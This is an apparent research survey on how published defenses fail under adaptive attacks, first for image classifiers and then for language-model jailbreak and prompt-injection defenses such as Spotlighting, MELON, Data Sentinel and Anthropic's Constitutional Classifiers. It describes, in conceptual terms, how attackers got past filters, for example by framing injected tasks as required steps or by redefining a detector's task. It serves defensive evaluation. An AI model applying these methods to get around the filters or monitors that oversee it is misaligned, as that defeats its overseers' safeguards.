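By 2018, many authors claimed that their defenses resisted attackers with full access to the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine defenses of this kind at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), leaving out those that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on spoiled gradients. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, always under the threat model that the defense's own paper had chosen. (One of the seven papers had proposed a way to recognize adversarial examples without offering it as a defense.)

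Some of the defenses process the image with steps that have no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. Since a compressed image looks much like the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the compression normally but computed the gradient as if the image had not been compressed. This approximation is slightly wrong at each step, but it is accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps. A paper on several such transformations had reported over 60% accuracy under attack for its strongest versions, but accuracy fell to 0% in the re-test.

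Other defenses add randomness, so the gradient changes each time it is computed. One such defense resized and padded each image at random. The strongest attack in the paper that proposed it left 32.8% accuracy, and the paper dismissed an attack covering more of the random patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

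A third group of defenses passes the image through a long chain of computations that makes the gradient shrink or grow drastically. PixelDefend, which tries to restore an altered image to a more natural one, had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10, but an attack reduced it to 9%. Defense-GAN works on a similar idea. It was the only defense to be partially rather than fully broken, by an attack that succeeded 45% of the time.

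Some of the original papers contained evidence that their defenses had been poorly tested. One defense, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. The paper reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model, but only 67% against adversarial examples made for a different model. An attacker with full access can also use examples made for other models, so accuracy against that attacker should never be the higher of the two. The paper's full-access attack was too weak, and a better one cut the accuracy to 30%.

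Athalye and colleagues list other signs of the same fault. A multi-step attack should beat a single-step one, a larger budget should help the attacker, and an attacker with no budget limit should always succeed. When a published result breaks one of these rules, the most likely explanation is a faulty attack.

### Thirteen defenses whose authors had tried to break them

Researchers took up the advice to use adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defense papers that included one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences again, and all thirteen did substantially worse than their papers had claimed. Ten of the thirteen papers had already tried an adaptive attack, according to Carlini (2020) in *Are adversarial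 example defenses improving?*

The table gives six of them, all on CIFAR-10. The budget is 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defense | Accuracy under attack, as claimed | After the re-test | Flaw in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | The attack followed the slope at single points of a very jagged surface |
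| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Unstable arithmetic ruined the gradients |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | The attack stopped after 10 steps |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | The attack averaged finished failures instead of averaging the gradient at each step |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | About 50% | 32% | The attack did not average over the defense's randomness |
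| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | The attack pursued the wrong goal |

Ensemble diversity, a defense that combines several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong answers, shows how ordinary these flaws could be. Tramèr and colleagues broke it with existing techniques, starting from the attack used in the original evaluation. Tripling that attack's step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps instead of 10 cut it to 20%, and running 250 cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times from different starting points left 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly altered image and works back toward the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

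The defense in the last row of the table is the most instructive, because its developers seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. It trains a separate detector for each class and rejects an image if no detector is confident about it. The developers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the score of the most confident wrong detector. But an attack can do that while raising the correct detector's score by the same amount, leaving the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and raised its score above all the others.

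Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that they broke all thirteen does not give a failure rate for the field. But they reported on every defense they initially selected, and the original authors acknowledged that the attacks worked in all but one case, where Tramèr and colleagues got no reply. Nasr and colleagues later found a similar pattern in defenses for language models.

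### What held up

Two of the nine defenses from 2018 kept their claimed accuracy. Both were forms of adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues derived from their min-max objective. The developer alters each training image to exploit the model's current weaknesses, then trains the model to label the altered image correctly. The attack approximates the inner maximum of the objective, and the training step works toward the outer minimum.

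Their best models kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. To check whether those attacks had missed points with much higher loss, they took a few images and restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each one. The searches ended in many different places, but the losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a rare point with much higher loss. Athalye and colleagues later attacked the CIFAR-10 model independently and measured 47% accuracy.

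Adversarial training works only as well as the attack used to generate its training examples. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, less than adversarial training alone, because the training used a weak attack from the paper that proposed the defense. Adding k-Winners Take All or ME-Net to adversarial training also made the model easier to fool, for the same reason.

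Defenses have improved since then, but slowly. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled figures from RobustBench, a public ranking that runs the same four attacks on every model. Under these attacks, the best CIFAR-10 model keeps 75.28% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, up from about 46% in 2017. The average across the 98 ranked models, none newer than 2024, is 53.44%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the average is 46.69% at half that budget.

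These models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. The best one labels 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Bunzel also compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models' accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 lower on ImageNet, and 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. However, most of the CIFAR-100 comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the same one.

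The RobustBench ranking is also limited because it uses a fixed set of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defense needs a different one. RobustBench's figures are most trustworthy for plain adversarial training, which leaves gradients usable for attacks, but even those figures are only upper bounds on a model's true robustness.

Certified robustness avoids that problem by replacing the attack with a proof that no change within the budget can alter a given image's label. The one-pixel classifier is simple enough to certify by hand. At x = 0.4 its raw score is −2, and the score changes by 20 per unit of x, so no change smaller than 2/20, or 0.1, can flip the label. Multiplying the score by 100, which made the attack fail, changes these figures to −200 and 2,000, but the bound is still 0.1.

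Proving robustness is much harder for real networks. Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that every earlier attempt had relied on approximations. An approximate proof can be sound and still guarantee less robustness than the model has, so failing to certify an image doesn't mean that an attack exists. The model's true robustness lies between the estimate from proofs, which tends to be too low, and the estimate from attacks, which is too high.

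Both methods protect only against the changes they define. A certificate is mathematically certain, but only for changes within its budget. A budget of 8/255 allows a faint alteration to every pixel, but it excludes rotating the picture by a few degrees or adding a small bright sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal. Athalye and colleagues point out that training on one measure of change gives only limited robustness under others. For this reason, *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, runs attacks under three measures.

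### The pattern repeats

Graph neural networks classify items using their links to other items, such as citations between papers, and an attacker can add or remove links. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) re-tested seven of the most popular defenses for these networks. Nearly all published evaluations in the field had used non-adaptive attacks, which are not tailored to the defense being tested, years after researchers on image classifiers had learned not to rely on such attacks. Against adaptive attacks, most of the seven defenses gave little or no improvement over an undefended model.

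Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes another image classifier defense, this one published at a leading computer security conference. The paper claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. No defense can achieve that, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same gray square. The model must then give the same answer every time, which is right for about one digit in ten. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%).

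Carlini changed one line of the authors' test code, and the accuracy fell to 0%. The code had replaced a usable gradient with an approximation, misapplying a technique that Athalye and colleagues had developed for cases where no gradient exists. The authors responded with a version containing a component that the paper had not described. Carlini broke that version with another one-line change, adding the approximation where the code needed it. He broke a third version by disabling a single line. The conference had already accepted the paper, and people who cite a paper may never learn of a break announced on a blog.

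### Were the authors careless, or is the test hard?

Some of the failures look like carelessness. A moment's thought about a gray square would have shown that the MNIST figure was impossible, without running any attack, but both the authors and the reviewers missed it. In 2017, most of the papers proposing the ten detectors followed none of the precautions that Carlini and Wagner recommended, some as basic as trying a strong attack.

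Neglect is only part of the explanation. By 2020 nearly all authors were attacking their own defenses, and the thirteen defenses still failed. Experts also get these tests wrong at first. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the randomized detector failed, and Tramèr and colleagues misjudged the defense they expected to hold. To show that a defense works, its author has to rule out every attack, since a single successful one is enough to break it. No standard procedure can do this, because the flaw was in a different place almost every time.

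The re-testers differed from the defenses' authors mainly in when they stopped testing. Their tools were already well known by 2020, but they treated a failed attack as a fault to investigate, while a defense's author could accept it as the result. Carlini points to incentives, since an author who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Reviewers couldn't make up for this, because each of the large machine learning conferences received 50 to 100 defense papers and had too few people qualified to check them. This explanation fits the record better than carelessness or difficulty alone, because the test is hard enough that an honest author can stop too early without noticing.

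Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) dissent in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, arguing that the standard itself is at fault because researchers give attackers unrealistic powers and then expect a model to resist them without help from the system around it. They examine a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records, in which the attacker is a doctor or nurse who has somehow obtained the detection model. Even the more modest version of the attack requires knowing tens of thousands of entries in a week's access log, while a typical doctor would see about 140. Real attackers also have to probe a system before they can fool it, and Eykholt and colleagues show that simple monitoring can catch much of that probing.

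Their argument is a good reason to keep some defenses that an all-knowing attacker can beat. It doesn't justify the claims from 2018 and 2020, because the researchers who made them had chosen the full-access threat model themselves. Carlini partly agrees with the complaint. He would like conferences to accept more papers on defenses that claim protection only against a limited attacker, and says reviewers tend to reject these in favor of papers that claim robustness against all attackers.

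## Why did language-model defenses that reported near-zero attack success fail later tests?

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025, presented at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve language-model defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defenses. Most of the twelve defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defense succeeded about 80% of the time or more against eleven of them and 71% of the time against the other.

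### The twelve defenses

Three of the defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that show the model which text to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. RPO adds a passage automatically optimized to block jailbreaks.

Another three defenses train the model itself further on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this mainly for jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign do it for prompt injections.

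Four of the defenses are guard models: the Protect AI detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Model Armor is proprietary. The other three are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks.

The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel instructs a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it, so Data Sentinel flags the text. MELON protects agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. It runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize what the tools returned. Summarizing doesn't require sending an email, so if the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, MELON flags the tool output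 as containing an injection.

### The attackers and what they could see

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. In each, the attacker tries some text, sees how well it works and uses the best attempts to produce better ones.

Gradient attacks adapt the slope-following method used on image classifiers. They work poorly on text because it changes in whole words instead of small steps, and the researchers used them only on RPO. Reinforcement-learning attacks train a language model to propose text that scores well, with 32 sessions of five tries for each case. Search attacks leave the attacking model unchanged and have it rewrite its more promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target for each scenario.

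The fourth family of attacks came from people. More than 500 took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Shorter successful attacks scored higher, so competitors had a reason to keep improving an attack that already worked.

Most of the prompt-injection tests, including the competition, used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, calendars, chat and travel bookings. Some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions. The researchers ran the search attack on 80 of its scenarios. They tested the jailbreak defenses on HarmBench.

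Some of these attackers had privileged information. The search attack received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Several of the reinforcement-learning attacks used the target model's probabilities for particular words, which ordinary users don't see. The competitors had less information. The organizers disguised the models' names and didn't tell competitors that a defense might be present, though competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

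The researchers checked every reported success by hand because automatic scoring can reward attempts that reveal nothing about the defense. In the StruQ tests, for example, the attacking model raised its score by repeating one string many times.

### Results

The table's static column gives the success rate of fixed or weaker attacks, and its adaptive column gives the success rate of an automated attack from the re-test.

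| Defense | Class | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | 0% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filtering | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 0% | 71% |
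| Model Armor | Filtering | 0% or 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | 0% | About 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

Several of the static rates are well above zero. Nasr and colleagues measured the rates for seven of the defenses (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the four filters) themselves, using AgentDojo's standard attack template with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, so these rates can differ from those the developers had reported. MetaSecAlign's 2% is the developers' figure, and the re-test measured 5%. Model Armor has two figures because the paper's detailed results show 28%, while its main chart shows 0%, as described by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) in *Prompt injection*.

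The static and adaptive columns also measure different things. The static rate for those seven defenses reflects one fixed template. The adaptive rate counts a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 queries worked, so part of the increase comes from more attempts. The same change raised the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense from 30% to 100%. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, also shows that a single attempt can understate how often attacks succeed. Its benchmark lets an attacker adjust over several rounds, but the success rate is 0% to 1% when only the first round is counted.

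The standard template was also too weak to test defenses on some models. It never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense installed, so any filter tested on that model would have appeared to give perfect protection. All seven defenses showed 0% attack success in the static test, but the search attack succeeded against them in 47% to 81% of scenarios, compared with 75% for GPT-5 Mini alone.

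A low attack success rate on the static test can be due to the model rather than the defense. With Spotlighting on the MetaSecAlign model, the template succeeded 1% of the time, but it succeeded only 5% of the time against that model alone. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the template's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

### The less clear cases

PIGuard did better than the other filters, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% on GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard achieved some of that resistance by disrupting ordinary work. With it installed, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's tasks when nobody was attacking, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filter would keep its advantage if its owners tuned it to an acceptable false-positive rate. With PromptGuard, the agent still completed 72% of its tasks, but the filter stopped very few attacks.

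The paper concludes that the prompting defenses add no robustness. Most of its results fit that conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Each figure comes from a single run of a search whose results vary a lot, so the drop may not be reliable. Spotlighting is still worth testing again on that model before ruling it out.

Human competitors and the search attack both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The search broke 69% of them within 800 queries, and the competitors together broke all 29. However, a scenario counted as broken if any competitor succeeded, while the search had only one run at each. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a team that relied on this search alone would have missed about a third of the weaknesses.

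The competition also measured how often individual submissions worked. For one MELON challenge on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, about one submission in nine succeeded without the defense and about one in 250 succeeded with it. Most other defenses showed no such benefit. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8% of the time with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it. People may have reused text that had already worked, since each pair of challenges used the same task. The filter itself is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

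### What the original tests missed

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching make the user's request more prominent, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from it. Many of the successful attacks instead presented the malicious task as a step that the request required. Paying closer attention to the request doesn't protect a model from these attacks, and a test built from distracting attacks can't reveal the problem. RPO uses a prompt tuned against earlier jailbreaks and automatically generated ones, and it didn't generalize to new attacks. Overall, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with prompting defenses and those that worked without them.

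A model trained to resist attacks can also learn to resist its training examples without learning to resist attacks in general. Most of the successful attacks on the trained models imitated instructions from the system's operator. Adversarial training for image classifiers had stayed effective only when developers kept generating new attacks against the current model during training. The three language-model defenses were trained on fixed or weaker attacks, so a benchmark of similar attacks mainly measured how well the models had learned those attacks.

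Filters are trained to recognize past attacks, but the injections that got through often read like routine office notes. Without the context, a filter has little basis for deciding whether the user would want the agent to act on such a note. The attacks still succeeded when the researchers combined several filters.

Data Sentinel's original tests included some adaptive attacks and a standard gradient attack, and the detector missed almost none. But the method relies on an injection making the model abandon its original task. The reinforcement-learning attack found wording that redefined the task, so the model could repeat the secret key and still do what the attacker wanted. The model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

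MELON runs the agent twice and depends on the attacker not knowing what the agent receives in the second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search with no knowledge of the defense still succeeded in 76% of scenarios because it found, by chance, text that triggered the malicious action only in the normal run. When the researchers gave the attacker MELON's paper and code, it deliberately searched for such text, and its success rate rose by about 19 points to 95%.

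*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) traces the prompt-injection failures in all four classes to the same design choice. Each defense in effect checks whether the retrieved text looks or behaves like an injection. The attacker controls that text and can reword it indefinitely without changing its purpose. The paper argues that a defense should instead check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change.

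They also re-tested seven of the twelve defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The highest attack success rate for each defense averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B the gap was smaller, at 11.5 points. As in the earlier result, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones, but their success rates were far lower this time. The static rate covers 420 cases and the adaptive rate covers 40 that they call a "vulnerable subset", so the choice of cases may explain part of the increase.

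### Can an attack be idealized too?

An attack that succeeds in a laboratory may depend on conditions that real attackers don't have. Few of them see a filter's confidence score, for example. Someone who hides instructions on a web page usually can't watch a stranger's agent read them, revise the wording and try again 800 times. A company can also suspend an account that keeps triggering its filter. On this view, the 2% attack success first reported for MetaSecAlign and the 96% found later are both diagnostic results, the first about the defense and the second about attacks.

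This objection predates the defenses. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics and often guess. Several of them worked at companies that defend such systems, including Meta and Norton. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found that 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks. Deployed systems differ from benchmarks because the model is usually one component among several, and an attacker may learn late or never whether an attempt worked.

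Their underlying argument is that anyone with enough resources can eventually get past a security measure, so its purpose is to make success more expensive. Apruzzese and colleagues cite the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks with nothing obvious in common, not optimizing an adversarial example. By that standard, MELON's drop in attack success from one in nine submissions to one in 250 is a real benefit, even though somebody eventually beat the defense.

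Nasr and colleagues deliberately set efficiency aside and leave more efficient attacks to future research, but many of their attacks succeeded with few queries. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack needed a median of 14 queries to first succeed, compared with 13 for the undefended model. The median for PIGuard was 46. GPT-5 Mini took more queries, with a median of 110 under MELON. These medians exclude scenarios that the search never broke, but most successful attacks used a small part of the 800-query budget.

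Competitors beat every challenge without seeing filter scores, knowing which defense they faced or computing gradients, which answers the complaint about privileged information. They still had an advantage over someone planting text on a web page, because they could see the agent's reasoning and retry as often as they liked. But several of these defenses are free to download, so a criminal could build a copy of the target, refine an attack privately and then use it once.

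How strong a system appears depends on the attacker's query budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested recent models against an attacker based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with the defending model's reasoning hidden. The most robust defender, also Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. Neither figure applies to every deployment. It may be reasonable to rely on the higher one for a service that can cut off attackers after 150 queries, but not for a model that anyone can query through thousands of accounts.

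Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will find whatever gap remains. How far that applies depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. A single injection that steals a company's passwords may be a disaster, whereas a spam filter that stops 99% of spam has done its job. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attacks as part of a broader defense.

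The objection therefore limits what the re-test can predict, because a 96% success rate in the laboratory doesn't mean that 96% of real attacks will succeed. The result still refutes a claim that the defense resists attackers who adapt to it, and the attack needed so few queries that it is hard to argue it could only be produced in a laboratory.

### Has testing changed?

Researchers had warned about static tests before *The Attacker Moves Second* appeared. In March 2025, Zhan and colleagues reported adaptive attacks on eight published defenses against prompt injection. The attacks beat all eight, with success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

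*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that many researchers still don't use adaptive tests. The survey reviewed 34 studies of systems that search the web and write reports from what they find. Fourteen of the studies evaluated a defense, and almost none of those used adaptive tests. Eight of the 14 evaluated defenses that relied on prompts or on detecting suspicious surface features, two approaches that had already failed elsewhere.

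Nine of the 14 studies first appeared in 2026, so most could have taken the re-test into account. However, the survey covers only one kind of agent, and not all 14 studies needed an adaptive attacker. One dealt with references that models invent with no attacker involved.

Luo and colleagues did test their own defense adaptively. They had devised an attack that contains no instructions and instead plants a fictitious standard for comparing products. A detector that looks for injected instructions failed to stop it. Their own defense labels the source of each piece of information, and they showed that an attacker could bypass it by spreading the fictitious standard across several websites.

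Two other recent papers adapt their attacks to the defense being tested, but in limited ways. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), which proposes a defense, trains a separate attacker against each model it protects. The attacker has the narrow goal of making the response start with one particular word. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines its attacks separately for each defense but allows only ten rounds. It describes adaptive testing of defenses for web-browsing agents as still limited in scope.

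RETA, a defense trained by He and colleagues, checks each action against the user's request. They ran six kinds of adaptive attack on it. None succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the averages on two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. These results are much stronger evidence than a score on a fixed set of attacks. But He and colleagues ran the attacks themselves, and most of the image defenses that failed in 2020 had also survived adaptive attacks by their own developers.

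A defense can survive adaptive testing. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to make a model reveal planted secrets. It made over 20,000 attempts against nine defense setups and eventually got past every one that relied on the model itself to protect the secrets. The only defense that held used ordinary program code to check each response before the user received it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Software can search for a known secret much more easily than it can judge whether an answer is harmful, so the result doesn't extend to jailbreaks in general.

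Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defenses, including CaMeL, that fix the agent's plan before reading untrusted material. Most of the chosen attacks would have failed automatically against these defenses because the planted text could not alter the plan. The researchers caution that such defenses suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing CaMeL and similar systems against an attacker who knows their rules. In June 2026, it described how well these systems withstand a strong, optimized attack as unknown.

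Adaptive tests are also harder to set up than static ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that earlier adaptive attacks are hard to compare because few have reproducible implementations. A defense's developers can run a static benchmark in an afternoon, but they may have to build their own attacker for an adaptive test, and a weak attacker will make the defense look more secure than it is.

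## What evidence supports the jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses now in use?

Anthropic uses guard models called Constitutional Classifiers to screen messages to its Claude models and the answers those models write. Companies that run a safeguard on their own product can pay people to attack it, count refusals on live traffic and fix the weaknesses they find. Anthropic has published results of all three kinds since January 2025. They cover several versions of the classifiers with very different strengths, so it matters which version each figure describes.

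### How written rules become a filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a filter should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry.

The researchers had a language model with no safety training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and they added harmless requests from contractors to limit false alarms. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate a new training set without first collecting real attacks.

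They trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier evaluates the whole prompt. The output classifier runs while the model is still writing, because users see the answer as it is generated. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

An answer that the filter stops stays stopped, and the training has to reflect that. Let z be the classifier's raw score after the latest token, and let σ convert a score to a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the classifier to make this mixture match the correct verdict:

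> p = (1 − ω) · σ(z) + ω · (the highest σ(z) so far)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. The term based on the highest score so far matches real use, where a single high score is enough to end the answer. But if training used only that term from the start, just one token in each answer would affect learning, and training could become unstable.

### The version that held and the version that was practical

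Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom took part actively. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a domain. The attackers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The researchers told the attackers how the system was designed and, for most of the program, let them retry after hearing which answers had passed.

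The attackers were informed, had a reason to succeed, and could adapt their attacks. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. Their total effort was an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a programming error that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer, and they didn't count it against the classifier. That is fair as a test of the classifier, but an attacker can benefit from a failure in any part of the product.

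The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That was too much for a commercial product, so the researchers built a second version from a smaller model, with more detailed rules about harmless content. This version covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post accompanying the paper, the attack success rate on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

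These commonly quoted figures come from a static test. Some of the jailbreaks were new to the classifiers, and some targeted classifiers in general, but no one adjusted an attack after seeing this version's responses. The researchers chose the blocking thresholds to catch as many of the jailbreaks in their dataset as possible within a limit on false alarms. This can inflate the final score if it includes the same attacks.

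The 0.38-point increase in refusals came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. The paper's 3,000 hours of human attacks therefore tested a different system from the one with the 0.38-point increase.

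### One week in public

In February 2025, Anthropic put online a version designed to block questions about chemical weapons and invited anyone to attack it, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the winners a total of $55,000.

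Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could update them and investigate people who kept triggering them.

Willison had a different complaint, that the company counted only universal jailbreaks. He thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would already reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend their standard by arguing that an amateur needs reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. The most successful attacker in the earlier test got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step has an independent 60% chance of yielding such an answer, someone who needs ten steps gets all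 ten about 0.6% of the time. But a trained chemist who is missing one step gets it 60% of the time. The universal standard is therefore a reasonable measure of protection against amateurs, though Willison's objection is strong when the attacker is an expert.

### What changed after the breaks

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found more weaknesses of several kinds, including universal jailbreaks, some before release and some after. Anthropic had given the testers, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI, unprotected models, design documents and live classifier scores. It patched some weaknesses individually, but restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would have left similar attacks possible.

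The earlier defense used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer, so it could miss harmful exchanges that look harmless unless the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that checks the answer alongside the request. It was harder to break but needed 50% more compute.

To reduce computation, the system screens every exchange with a lightweight filter and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. In the final version, the filter is a probe that reads activations Claude has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because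 they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

The table compares the versions. A high-risk break is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | High-risk breaks | Attack attempts | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
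| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The production version clearly needs much less extra computing than the last generation. Anthropic puts the added computing at about 1% of what it takes to run the model it protects. The gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few high-risk breaks. If the production version were as easy to break per attempt as the last generation, 198,000 attempts would yield about 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, but they would yield one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

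Jailbreaks that get past the classifiers can also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to a set of difficult science questions and found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who uses such a jailbreak may therefore get inaccurate instructions. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that somebody could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

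Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, when Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design alongside the new one, the older design's refusal rate was 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a filter's verdicts on live traffic are recorded for measurement. This is a good way to count refusals, but it doesn't show how attackers would respond to the filter.

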